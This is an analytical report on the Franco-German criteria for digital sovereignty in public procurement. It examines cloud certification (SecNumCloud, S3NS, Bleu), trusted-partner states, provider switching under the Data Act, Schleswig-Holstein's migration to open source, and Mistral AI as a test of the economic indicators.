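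The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the criteria for immunity from foreign law to the current version of SecNumCloud, 3.2, which dates from 2022. A 2024 French law known as SREN gives these criteria legal force. It requires state cloud projects that handle sensitive data to use a service that is immune from extraterritorial laws, which in practice means one with SecNumCloud. Operators of vital importance, whose failure would endanger the country, also need SecNumCloud for any critical system they put in the cloud.

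The certificate takes time to get. Free Pro, the business arm of the French telecoms group Iliad, announced on 1 December 2026 that its private cloud had qualified after more than two years of work (Boero, 2026, *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*). But the choice of certified services is growing. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported in September that OVHcloud's public cloud and Numspot's IaaS had qualified.

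S3NS, a subsidiary of the French technology group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology and received the SecNumCloud certificate on 17 December 2025. Thales' own account, *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, describes an operation independent of Google, with access to Google's source code for audits. Strubel confirmed this access and said that French teams can inspect and test every update before they install it, though no inspection will find every flaw. He noted, with some irony, that Google's updates at S3NS receive much closer scrutiny than the Microsoft updates that French ministries install almost automatically.

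Bleu applies the same idea to Microsoft 365 and Azure. Two French companies, Capgemini and Orange, each own half of it, according to Orange Business. At the end of April 2026, S3NS was the only venture of this type with a SecNumCloud certificate. Bleu had expected its own in the first half of the year, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*. Clapaud's *Le cloud Bleu est là* (2026) reports that Bleu became generally available in October with several dozen services.

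The seat criterion gives these results when a buyer applies it to real structures:

| Structure | Does it meet the seat criterion? | Remaining exposure | Criterion that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of an American group | No, unless the United States counts as a trusted partner | The parent can obtain data or stop the service | Limits on extraterritorial access |
| S3NS | Yes | Google's technology and updates | Disclosure of technical dependencies; substitutability |
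| Bleu | Yes | Microsoft's technology and updates | Disclosure of technical dependencies; substitutability |
| European provider with American business, such as OVHcloud | Yes | Orders addressed to the provider itself | Disclosure of legal dependencies; limits on extraterritorial access |

The criterion works well for subsidiaries of American companies, the most common case in the European cloud market. It does not address licensed technology. It also refers to a single top-holding company, while Bleu has two owners with equal shares. This doesn't matter for Bleu because both owners are French, but it is unclear how the criterion would apply to an equal venture between a French and an American company.

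The remaining dependence on Google would matter more the longer a disruption lasted. An American order to stop the service would not take effect immediately at S3NS, because Google does not operate it. But if Google had to stop supplying updates for a long period, security would deteriorate quickly. Strubel said this would happen with any type of cloud. Every SecNumCloud-qualified service contains some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or the software that divides a server among customers. He therefore considers the common distinction between "hybrid" and purely French clouds misleading.

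In a written question to the government, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale warned that Bleu and S3NS look French but still depend on American technology. He argued that an official seal of approval would lead public bodies to choose them in the belief that they were safe, and would make a truly sovereign cloud less likely to develop. This is a good argument about industrial policy and long-term dependence, but a weaker one about access to data, because a customer of S3NS is much less exposed to an American warrant than a customer who buys directly from Google.

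The joint paper could accommodate both views if buyers considered the questions separately. The seat criterion and the limits on foreign access concern who can be ordered to hand over data today. Disclosure of technical dependencies shows what would happen if updates stopped, and the substitutability dimension covers switching to an alternative. Strubel similarly recommends using a certificate to guarantee protection from the major risks and a score to measure the degree of dependence. Protection from foreign law, he said, is necessarily binary, so a good overall score can hide full exposure to it.

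### Should a provider's origin matter?

The internet industry association eco favours requirements on security, data protection, transparency and switching between providers rather than blanket rules on country of origin. This approach has an advantage, because a European head office does not make a careless provider secure. An American provider may offer better protection against criminals, who threaten most town halls more often than US investigators do.

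But a provider's exposure to foreign law depends on who owns and controls it. An American parent company can promise to store data in Germany and to contest every order to hand it over, but if a court rejects its objection, it has to comply. A security audit can't prevent this, because the provider is obeying the law of its home country. The location of the owner's headquarters therefore helps a buyer judge this risk in a way that eco's requirements on security and transparency would not.

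A European headquarters is still only an indicator. OVHcloud has its headquarters in France and still receives foreign legal orders. OSBA objects that a European company may sell software that nobody else can inspect, or that an American competitor may buy the company. The most accurate requirement would be that no third country can legally force the provider to disclose data or suspend the service. This would apply to companies of every nationality and fit eco's demand for specific requirements. It would also take far more work to check than the location of a headquarters, because the answer depends on foreign case law and on the details of the provider's business abroad.

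How much a supplier's origin matters also depends on the technology. A European company can run an American cloud without the supplier's involvement, but in 5G networks the supplier has to work directly on the network. ANSSI concluded that some 5G suppliers have to be excluded. A single rule on origin would be too strict for the cloud or too lenient for 5G.

Commercial interests are also involved. Fermigier welcomes the seat criterion as the European preference that his association has been demanding. According to Propp, OVHcloud estimates that it would need 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement to be closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. The legal risk is still real, but these interests are a reason to ask whether each proposed rule would reduce foreign access to data or only the number of bidders.

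The strength of the case for considering a provider's origin depends on what the buyer fears. Swire and Daskal describe the American warrant as possibly the strictest standard in the world for police access to communications. An authority that stores only an events calendar in the cloud has little reason to worry about such a warrant. Sanctions are a more serious concern because they can hit an institution for its political decisions. Officials of the International Criminal Court lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to services such as Amazon and Airbnb after the United States sanctioned them in 2025. The provider's ownership should matter a great deal to a court or a foreign ministry.

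### Which countries are trusted partners?

A provider can also meet the seat criterion if its top-holding company is headquartered in a trusted international partner state, under "certain risk-based conditions" that the governments do not specify. Elsewhere they describe trusted partners as those that respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law and meet fundamental standards of data protection. The list begins with the words "in particular", so it may not be complete.

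BMDS officials deliberately left the meaning of "trustworthy" open in May 2026, and the published text does not settle it. The text does not name any countries or a body to decide what counts as trustworthy. It also has no procedure for withdrawing trust, and an authority would need to know about one before signing a ten-year contract.

The United States is the most important doubtful case. It could be considered trusted because it is formally an ally of France and Germany, and the Commission has approved its data protection for commercial transfers from the EU. However, its laws on data access and sanctions are the reason for much of the European debate. If the United States counted as trusted, a subsidiary of Microsoft or Google could meet the seat criterion, and the criterion would exclude few of the providers that dominate the market. OSBA told BMDS that it would be very critical of classifying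 proprietary American cloud companies as trusted.

The status of other democracies is also uncertain. The Department of Justice lists Australia, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom among the countries that claim the power to compel disclosure of data stored abroad. All four might fit the general description of a trusted partner, but each could in principle issue an order like the one OVHcloud received from Canada. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, and the joint paper counts value created there under its economic dimension. But the seat criterion covers only EU member states, so a Norwegian provider would need recognition as a trusted partner.

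China would struggle to meet the conditions on democracy and the rule of law. The definition therefore settles the cases that few people dispute, but not those on which buyers need guidance. The Commission's CADA proposal instead sets specific conditions on a third country's laws.

ANSSI has reservations about rating countries. Strubel told the deputies that SecNumCloud and the French 5G law identify the means by which a foreign state could put pressure on France, whether or not it intends to use them, and do not classify partners. He argued that decisions about technology can bind a country for 20 or 30 years, and that nobody can guarantee today's alliances will last as long. His argument is convincing for critical systems, but it fits poorly with the category of trusted partners, which his government accepted seven weeks later. For ordinary uses, a list of acceptable countries would be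 simpler and keep more suppliers in the market.

The governments want to respect the EU's free trade agreements, which may further limit their choice. Some of these agreements open public contracts to foreign bidders, so a country that is not a trusted partner could still have a treaty right to equal treatment for its companies. The joint paper gives trade commitments priority but does not explain how a buyer should apply the seat criterion in such a case.

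### No test for sensitive data

The fourth dimension has no criteria. France and Germany describe the protection of the most sensitive data as indispensable for stability, growth and innovation, and call on the Commission to define the "highest protection standards" for it. They want these standards to include safeguards against cyberattacks and the effects of non-EU extraterritorial laws, and to make privacy-enhancing technologies mandatory. These technologies limit how much personal or confidential information a system reveals while it handles data.

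An authority therefore has nothing to measure when rating a provider on this dimension. The paragraph does not specify which data is "most sensitive", who decides this, whether the data must stay in the EU, who may hold the encryption keys, or whether a provider with an American parent can ever qualify. The criterion on extraterritorial access under the first dimension covers part of the subject but has no threshold either.

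The demand for mandatory technology could be hard to meet. If the Commission chose confidential computing, it would be requiring a technique that the head of ANSSI does not yet trust for general use. Simpler methods, such as removing names from a dataset, are available now, but they do not suit a population register, which is useful only if it contains names.

France already has a standard for such cases, SecNumCloud, but the two governments did not propose it, probably because they disagree about the method. At the hearing, the committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, noted that the German cybersecurity agency works with several levels of control. Strubel replied that Germany had not opted for a demanding certificate of this kind. He expected the European debate to be as much about how to verify the criteria as about the criteria themselves. According to Hogan Lovells, member states had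 earlier failed to agree on rules about immunity from foreign law for the planned European cloud certificate, and the drafters removed them. By asking the Commission to set the standard, Paris and Berlin could publish a common position without resolving this question of method.

Until a European standard exists, authorities have to decide for themselves which data needs special protection. For non-critical systems, Strubel advises identifying the sensitive data, not collecting it all in one place, and keeping it out of environments subject to extraterritorial laws. This can be difficult when no equivalent European service exists. In 2023, the French data protection authority and French courts concluded that only Microsoft had the technical and operational capabilities to run the Health Data Hub, which holds health data on people living in France. The government has since decided to move it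 to a French provider.

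## Changing providers, open standards and open source

The fifth dimension, substitutability and interoperability, concerns how systems are built. A decision to leave a provider, like the French government's for its Health Data Hub, has little effect if the system cannot run anywhere else. France and Germany want designs that avoid one-sided dependence on any state or company and let users change provider and technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure". The text BMDS published then lists five characteristics, introduced with "could include", so a system does not have to show all five.

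### What each criterion prevents

Modular design means building a system from parts that an authority can replace one at a time. Without it, a dispute over one part can force the authority to replace the whole system. A town with separate programs for email, calendars and files can replace the calendar program and keep the others.

With open data formats and interfaces, customers do not have to stay with a provider to keep using their files. A format is open if its specification is public and any software maker may use it. One example is OpenDocument, the format of the free office suite LibreOffice. An interface is the point where two programs exchange data. If it is open, a competitor can connect a replacement without the first supplier's permission. The governments also want European rules to require modularity, open interfaces and open formats, so that products are interchangeable across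 borders. Buyers cannot test a product against this criterion because it is a task for legislators.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all the components in a piece of software. Buyers can use it to check before buying whether a product depends on a component from a single company. OSBA, the German open source association, adds that it shows whether the components' licences are compatible and whether a newly discovered security flaw affects the product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM from 11 December 2027, but the SBOM will have to cover only the top-level components. France and Germany want "complete and traceable" documentation that includes interfaces.

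The last criterion combines migration paths, exit concepts and multi-vendor strategies. A migration path is a planned sequence of steps for moving data and staff to a new system. An exit concept, settled before the purchase, covers the format in which a departing customer gets its data back, who pays, and how long the old supplier has to help. Authorities need such plans even when they are content with a product, because the supplier may stop supporting it. For example, Office Online Server, which handles documents for locally run SharePoint systems, will get no more security updates from 1 January 2027 (Behörden Spiegel, 2026).

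A multi-vendor strategy divides work among several suppliers so that none of them can set the price for everything. In a presentation on its open source strategy, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein calls the extra cost of relying on one supplier a "Monopolaufschlag" (monopoly surcharge).

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein is also an unusually well-documented example of a public administration changing its software. Its parliament voted in 2020 for open source and a multi-vendor strategy, according to DigitalHub.SH's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, a presentation for companies. Niemeyer (2026), in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*, says the project covers 60,000 computers. LibreOffice replaces Microsoft Office, Open-Xchange and Thunderbird replace Exchange and Outlook, and Nextcloud replaces SharePoint. The state has only begun to replace Windows with Linux.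 In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the state chancellery in Kiel had moved more than 200 employees to Linux.

The email migration began in April 2025 and developed problems that summer. The digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, explained them in Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter to three parliamentary committees. The state had decided to transfer every mailbox in full so that employees would not have to sort their old data. By mid-September it had moved more than 29,000 accounts and 9 million calendar entries, many with files attached. The database design that Open-Xchange had agreed with Dataport, the public IT provider that runs the system, could not handle that much data. Scheduling a meeting was at times so slow that Schrödter called the delays no longer acceptable.

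Engineers rearranged the database over four evenings, and the state postponed some transfers, including at the state police. Email kept working throughout because the modular design, which handles email and the calendar in separate components, kept the fault from spreading.

DigitalHub.SH reports totals of 41,500 mailboxes, nearly 139 million emails and appointments, and about 2,000 incidents, or one for every 21 mailboxes. Change managers, who prepare employees for the new software and support them, worked more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, roughly ten years' work for one person.

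The state presents the financial result as a clear success. According to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*, the state expected to save over 15 million euros in licence costs in 2026 and a similar amount in later years, with a one-off investment of 9 million in 2026. At that rate, the savings would recover the investment in a little over seven months. But the 9 million excludes everything the state spent before 2026, including the change managers' hours. The 15 million is also not a net gain. Schrödter (2026), in *Open Source*, slides for a conference in Bern, dates the saving to 2025 and adds that the state reinvests the money in open source, regional expertise and innovation.

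Specialist applications, the programs that authorities use for particular tasks, have proved the hardest to change. By late 2025, almost 80% of workplaces in Schleswig-Holstein outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. The others still needed Word or Excel because a specialist application relied on them. In its digital strategy, the state aims to move these applications to open source by the end of 2030 if this is economical and technically possible, with exceptions for programs that several departments or states share. If it meets this target, the change will have taken ten years from the parliamentary vote.

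The main costs correspond to the criteria as follows:

| Where time or money went | Documented scale | Criterion that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring emails and appointments | Nearly 139 million items | Open data formats and interfaces |
| Slow calendar after the transfer | Weeks of intermittent delays | Migration path with a test at full load; modular design |
| Preparing and supporting employees | Over 16,000 hours in eight months | Migration path |
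| Specialist applications that need Word or Excel | About 20% of workplaces outside the tax administration | Modular design; open interfaces |
| Converting workplaces and improving the new software | 9 million euros in 2026 | Economic exit concept |

An SBOM would not have made any of this much cheaper, although one that covered interfaces might have shown earlier which applications relied on Word. The criteria also do little about training. A migration path can schedule it, but employees have to learn a new program even if its file format is open. Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (October 2026) reported that almost half of the state's employees rated the change positively. The project had annoyed many of them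 a year earlier, so this is a respectable result, though it doesn't show much enthusiasm.

### What the Data Act already requires

For cloud services, EU law already regulates part of this. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a right to switch to another provider or to their own equipment. Its main rules are:

- The contract may require at most two months' notice.
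- The provider then has 30 days to complete the switch, must help the customer and must keep the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months, but has to justify this. The customer can also extend the period once.
- The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
- Providers may charge only their own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 nothing at all. They can still demand a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.
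- Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable measures to help the customer reach comparable functionality with the new provider. Providers of other cloud services must offer open interfaces free of charge and export data in a common machine-readable format.

Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on charges. In November 2025 the Commission proposed further relief for certain custom-made services and smaller providers.

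These rights would not have helped Schleswig-Holstein with its copies of Office 2016, because the Data Act does not cover software that customers install on their own computers. The joint paper covers such software. It also covers decisions made before the purchase, such as whether an authority divides its systems into modules, buys from several vendors and knows which components it depends on. The Data Act obliges the old provider to let the customer leave, but it cannot ensure that a replacement is available. Even with a replacement ready, Schleswig-Holstein took about half a year to migrate its email, so a 30-day deadline for the old provider solves only part of the problem.

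A customer can enforce the Data Act, but the joint paper's exit concepts bind a provider only if the customer has put them in the contract.

### "Can and should", or "must"?

Germany's press release gives open source a more prominent role than the paper does. BMDS lists its "konsequenten Einsatz", or consistent use, as part of what the definition means in practice. In the paper, open source solutions "can and should play an important role" in making systems replaceable. "Should" expresses a preference, and a buyer can choose a closed product without facing consequences or having to explain why.

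OSBA, which had demanded a "must", wanted buyers to give that explanation. It also proposed prioritising open source first, then European suppliers, then local skills to develop and maintain the software. Fermigier, of the French free-software association CNLL, likewise regrets that the paper contains no enforceable "open source first" rule, a phrase the Commission uses in its CADA proposal. But he acknowledges that open source and open standards appear in three of the six dimensions, which he calls unprecedented for a Franco-German text of this kind.

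Both associations represent companies that would profit from such a rule, but some politicians want one too. Schrödter, a Christian Democrat like the chancellor, calls for a law that gives open source and open standards priority in procurement. The federal government has been more cautious. At the Berlin summit in November 2025, Merz promised "sovereign digital workplaces" for the federal administration within three years but left open whether it would give up Microsoft Office, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. Parts of the Chancellery already use openDesk, an open source alternative.

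Fermigier also criticizes how authorities divide up their contracts. Open source software usually involves a maker, which writes and repairs the code, and an integrator, which installs it and adapts it to the customer's systems. An integrator that wins a contract covering both kinds of work can often use the code without paying the maker. Fermigier wants separate contracts, one for the maker's subscription or support and one for integration. He considers this the most decisive measure for the economic survival of Europe's open source industry, but the joint paper does not mention it.

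His proposal would make the fifth dimension more credible, because an authority can hardly rely on a replacement that nobody pays to maintain. But with separate contracts, the authority has to work out who is responsible when something breaks. According to DigitalHub.SH, dividing responsibility between the state's IT management, Dataport and the software companies is one of the biggest difficulties in Schleswig-Holstein.

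### Open code still needs a maintainer

Open source gives customers the right to hire someone else, but they may still depend on the company that knows the code. Schleswig-Holstein, for example, replaced OneNote, Microsoft's digital notebook, with a Nextcloud application that lacked some of its functions. A liberal deputy asked when the missing functions would arrive, but the state government gave no date in its reply, Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive* (2025). It said it had told Nextcloud what it needed, and the company would develop the functions as part of its regular release planning, which also takes other customers' wishes into account.

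That sounds much like a customer waiting for Microsoft, except that the state could legally pay another company to write the missing functions, or write them itself. It has used this freedom elsewhere by funding an accessibility assistant for LibreOffice. But a separate version of a program needs its own updates for as long as anyone uses it, so small authorities will rarely find it worthwhile to maintain one. An authority that rents open source software from a cloud provider also depends on that provider to return its data and to keep the service running until the authority has moved.

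Schrödter goes too far when he argues that only open source, not contracts or regulation, can remove dependence on closed software. The Data Act makes it cheaper to leave a closed cloud service, and his own administration depends on contracts with Open-Xchange, Nextcloud and Dataport. Open source improves a customer's position most when several companies can maintain the same program. A buyer could therefore ask how many companies can do this, and would learn more from the answer than from the licence alone.

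A strict rule could also exclude the better product. Some employees in Schleswig-Holstein had used OneNote to document complex matters, and the new notebook could not replace it for that work. The state approved 55 temporary licences, 45 of them for its central police offices, which let staff keep using OneNote while they had no substitute. Each applicant had to show how it would replace OneNote by the end of 2026.

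This is an argument against a rule without exceptions, but OSBA did not ask for such a rule. The procedure in Kiel is stricter than the duty to give reasons that OSBA proposed, because each exception expires and requires a plan for ending it. A similar rule would have improved the joint paper by giving "should" some practical force, while leaving authorities free to buy a closed product when nothing else meets their needs.

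### How much time and money is reasonable?

France and Germany do not put a figure on "reasonable time and financial expenditure". In Schleswig-Holstein, both time and cost depend heavily on what is counted. The email migration took about half a year, but the whole project will take at least ten years. The investment in 2026 equals about seven months of saved licence fees, but including the costs of earlier years would raise that figure.

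A measurable version would first have to define when a switch is complete. That could be the day the new software is on every computer or the day employees can do their work with it, and Stender's criticism suggests that these can be far apart. A measurable version would also have to list the costs that count, including training, converting specialist applications and paying for two systems at once, and set limits on time and cost. For instance, an authority could require that another provider be able to take over within 90 days and for no more than one year's fees. These numbers are invented, and sensible ones would differ between an office suite and a population register.

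Finally, somebody would have to test whether the limits are realistic. The authority could export a copy of the data once a year, have a second provider load it, and record how long this takes and what is missing. This would be more convincing than a supplier's promise that the data is portable.

The time limit for switching should also depend on why the authority is leaving. If prices rise, it can plan the move over months while still using the old service. If sanctions force the supplier to stop, it must switch within the time it can work without the service, which may be a few hours for a hospital or a court.

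## Building skills, industry and infrastructure in Europe

A hospital that loses access to its American software can switch within hours only if another provider already has the staff, programs and servers to take over. Most of the criteria in the joint paper are meant to ensure that such providers exist. The second dimension (designing, deploying and using technologies), the third (economic value creation) and the sixth (infrastructure resilience) account for 19 of its 31 bullet points.

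Under the sixth dimension, France and Germany also state their long-term aim of having critical IT infrastructure under domestic control that will "in future primarily rely on solutions from EU Member States", but they set no date for it.

### What the governments ask for

| Subject | What France and Germany want | What an assessor would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | A scientific base that can lead in fields such as AI, chips and quantum technology; digital skills for citizens; experts in standards bodies | Europe |
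| Skilled staff | Enough people to buy, develop and run digital systems | The buyer and Europe |
| Growth capital | Better access to finance for start-ups, including venture capital | Europe |
| Demand | Strategic public procurement; more industrial demand for key technologies | Europe |
| Jobs and research sites | Employees, research, operational control and technology suppliers in the EU | The service and its provider |
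| Computing capacity | Enough "sovereign data centres" on suitable sites | Europe |
| Energy | Competitive prices; secure and sustainable supply; optimised hardware life cycles | Europe for prices, the provider for the rest |
| Chips and other components | Diversified supply chains; interchangeable hardware and software | The provider and Europe |
| Networks | Fast networks everywhere | Europe |
| Space services | Access to satellite communication, earth observation and navigation | Europe |

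Europe has a severe shortage of capital. A deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, which puts private American investment in AI at 285.9 billion dollars in 2025. At a hearing on 12 May, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral AI, testified that he would gladly have taken investment from European venture funds, but there were none (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). France also lacks pension funds that could pay for very large data centres, so builders look for that money abroad.

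Since then a public fund has begun to fill part of the gap. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and South Korea's Samsung were two of the three lead investors in Mistral's 3 billion euro funding round in September.

Computing capacity will take longer to build. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened tenders in July for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. The Commission hopes for more than 30 billion euros of investment, but the sites are not expected to operate before 2027 or 2028.

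The governments may be wrong to emphasise the price of energy. Mensch estimated that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of turning power into AI output, so halving its price would reduce the total by only about 5%. He was more worried about who gets the power. France has an average surplus of about 9 gigawatts, and he expected the companies with the most capital to take it within two years. EU law requires neutral access to electricity, so France cannot reserve the surplus for European firms. Mensch competes for that power himself, but the problem he describes is real, because a new data centre in France adds little to European independence if an American provider rents all of it. The joint paper asks for "sovereign" data centres without defining which ones qualify.

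### Scoring a product on the state of a continent

Only one of the eight criteria under the second dimension is mainly about the product. Under it, users should be able to help develop the technology, especially through open source, and connect it to other systems. Another criterion, on skilled staff, is largely about the buying authority. The other six concern research policy, finance, industrial demand and standards, where all bidders face much the same conditions.

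This distorts the score if an authority averages the eight criteria, each marked from 0 to 4. Suppose product A gets 4 and product B gets 0 on the one criterion that describes the product, and both get 2 on the other seven. A's average is 2.25 and B's is 1.75. The largest possible difference between two products shrinks to half a point in the average, and a slightly higher mark in another dimension could cancel it.

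A minimum score does not solve the problem. If the authority requires an average of at least 2, B fails. But if conditions in Europe improve and the seven shared marks rise to 3, B's average becomes 2.63 and it passes, even though the product is the same. These marks are invented, but any average that mixes the two kinds of criteria has this problem.

An authority comparing bids should therefore leave out the criteria that describe Europe as a whole. Those are useful to a ministry deciding where to spend research money, or to the Commission when it reports on progress. For an individual service, the governments suggest five indicators under the third dimension: where its employees are located, where its research and development takes place, where operational control sits, how much it relies on European technology suppliers, and how much value it creates in the EU. They want these indicators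 to measure the service's share of value added in the EU, but provide no formula or minimum.

Even the third dimension contains a criterion that no bidder can meet, the digital literacy of European citizens.

### Applying the indicators to Mistral AI

Mistral is a good test because the French government considers it a success. In the press release that BMDS published with the joint paper, Anne Le Hénanff cited Mistral's partnership with SAP as evidence that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of administrations and companies. Mistral develops language models, many of them "open", meaning customers can download, adapt and run them on their own machines.

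Mistral does well on the share of its employees in Europe. *How many employees work at Mistral AI?*, a page by the American workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts 68.1% of them in Western Europe, with North America next. Western Europe includes England, where Mistral has had staff since it began, so a buyer would have to ask the company for the exact EU share.

Mistral's research is also mostly done in Europe, as far as public information shows. Mensch testified that the company trains its new generation of models in France, on the country's largest computing cluster. But it also recruits research engineers in Palo Alto, California, according to the job board of a16z, one of its American venture capital investors. The governments ask whether "key" research and engineering is in the EU, so an assessor would have to decide whether the Californian jobs count as key.

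Operational control depends on what the customer buys. Mistral AI says in its August 2026 announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, that most customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Others use Mistral's servers and can choose between Europe and the United States. Mistral also offers a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Microsoft distributes Mistral's models through Foundry, its tool for building AI applications.

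| What the customer uses | Who developed the model | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral model on the customer's own servers | Mistral | The customer |
| Mistral model in Mistral's European region | Mistral | Mistral, with limited transfers to subcontractors that may be elsewhere |
| Mistral model through Microsoft's Foundry | Mistral | Microsoft |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in Mistral's European region | Z.ai | Mistral |

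The company's name on an invoice is therefore a poor guide to the score. A Mistral model in Foundry combines European research with American operation, while GLM-5.2 on Mistral's servers combines Chinese research with European operation. The score can also change during a contract. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that Mistral had added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, previously only Ireland. In the same update, Mistral stopped promising to notify customers of such changes.

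Mistral does worst on the supplier indicator. In March 2026 it borrowed 830 million dollars to buy 13,800 graphics processors from the American company Nvidia (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). It also houses equipment at a Paris campus of Digital Realty, an American data centre company (MSP Channel, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*). This does not fit the governments' example of "predominant reliance on European technology suppliers".

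Most of the value could still arise in Europe. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that a one-gigawatt site costs about 10 billion dollars a year and can bring in about 20 billion. If its operator imported everything except electricity, about 9 billion, or 45% of revenue, would go abroad. The European operator and its power supplier would keep the other 55%. The service would therefore pass a test that required most of the value to arise in the EU but fail one that required mostly European suppliers. The joint paper treats both as signs of the same thing.

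Mistral is still far from that scale. Its research budget for 2026 was 1 billion euros, about as much as the annual revenue it hoped to reach by the end of the year, and some of this money pays for training on the same American chips. In May Mensch aimed for one gigawatt by 2029, but by the summer the target had moved to 2030.

The third and sixth dimensions can also conflict. Every Nvidia processor that Mistral installs in France improves the sixth by adding to European computing capacity, but worsens the third by reducing the share of European suppliers. Microsoft's agreement with Mistral is a larger example. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, and that Microsoft's customers will be able to use the French data centres. The deal gives Europe a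 large amount of computing under French control, but also makes an American company a very large customer of Europe's best-known AI company.

For a buyer who fears a sudden cut-off, operational control should count for more than the origin of the chips. An American export ban would make it hard for Mistral to expand or replace worn-out processors, but the ones it already owns would probably keep working for some time. If Microsoft had to suspend Foundry, customers using Mistral's model there would lose access at once. The chips' origin matters more to a government that wants Europe to have an AI industry in ten years.

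None of the five indicators directly measures where the profits go. Mensch said American venture funds hold less than 30% of Mistral, and conceded that part of their returns will flow back to the United States. He thinks it matters more where a company reinvests in research. When a foreign group fully controls a European subsidiary, he argued, all the revenue goes back to headquarters.

### Can public buyers create an industry?

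France and Germany hope for a "virtuous circle" in which public authorities buy sovereign solutions, the suppliers use the income to invest and hire in the EU, and the stronger industry makes Europe less dependent. Fermigier, of the CNLL, praises the criteria on local suppliers, skilled jobs and research sites, but regrets that the governments provide no budget for any of it.

Mensch testified that a data-centre developer with contracts to sell its computing power over the next five or seven years can borrow against them and build before its competitors do. He said that public spending makes up nearly half of Europe's economy, and that the United States has used such spending to support research since the 1940s. He wants Europe to concentrate public orders where it is already strong, which in his view is AI, and this would benefit his company, Mistral.

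Mistral has already tried this model, mainly with private customers. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations have committed to buy computing capacity, most of which does not exist yet. They include ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. ASML had led an earlier funding round for Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an independent customer's would be.

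These contracts run for about five years and allow no early exit. This commitment lets Mistral finance the construction, but the criteria on exit plans and multiple vendors are meant to prevent such lock-in. A public authority that signed such a contract would help build a European industry but give up its freedom to leave early.

Public buyers also have less money than the idea of a virtuous circle suggests. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a French parliamentary inquiry estimated that about 1.5 billion euros of public software spending goes to non-European suppliers each year. Redirecting all of it to one AI company would cover less than a fifth of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site. Mistral earns only about 20% of its software revenue from public customers, half of that in France. But 1.5 billion euros a year would be an enormous sum for smaller software companies,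 whose main cost is programmers.

### European or open?

OSBA gave the third dimension a low rating because European suppliers can also lock customers in or accept an American takeover. *What does 'Buy European' even mean?*, a post on the blog of Dries Buytaert, creator of the open source web software Drupal, similarly argues that a closed product with a perfect sovereignty score can lose it through a single acquisition.

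The disagreement is narrower than OSBA's rating suggests. OSBA also asks the state for targeted demand and a strategic procurement policy. It argues that Germany and Europe already have a capable open source industry, so authorities only need to buy more existing software, not develop it from scratch. It also sees an advantage in European suppliers, because a producer under the same legal system as its customer is less exposed to geopolitical conflict. Both camps therefore want public money to build an industry, but they differ over whether a supplier's location or the openness of its code should come first.

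The governments want to reduce the risk of a sale through strategic state investment and protection against takeovers from third countries that affect security. Mensch says Mistral turns down offers and plans to list on the stock exchange eventually, but its shareholders could change their minds. Open models protect customers even if the shareholders sell, because a customer who has downloaded one can keep using it, although the new owner might not release the next version.

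That protection covers only software, because a customer who rents computing power has no copy of the data centre to fall back on. OSBA's order of priorities therefore makes more sense for an office suite or a records system than for large-scale computing, where Europe first needs someone to build the capacity. OSBA itself considers European control of infrastructure particularly relevant.

Some economists reject preferences altogether. In *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, an article for the trade-policy think tank ECIPE, Bauer argues that aggressive "Buy European" rules would burden public institutions and businesses and could put Europe further behind in technology. He notes that small and medium-sized European cloud providers and software firms lead the campaign for such rules. EuroStack's *Manage the Dependency, or Build the Autonomy?*, a response to a different economic critique, accepts that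 badly designed rules will fail and concludes that Europe should design better ones.

One reasonable way to judge a European preference is by whether the companies it favours learn to compete without it. Mistral makes about a quarter of its sales outside Europe, where no European preference helps it. If a supplier still sold only to its own government after ten years, that would support Bauer's case.

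### What trade agreements allow

France and Germany also limit the third dimension because they give priority to trade commitments. They want its indicators to remain "compatible with an open and competitive market approach", and they accept that part of a product's value may be created in trusted third countries.

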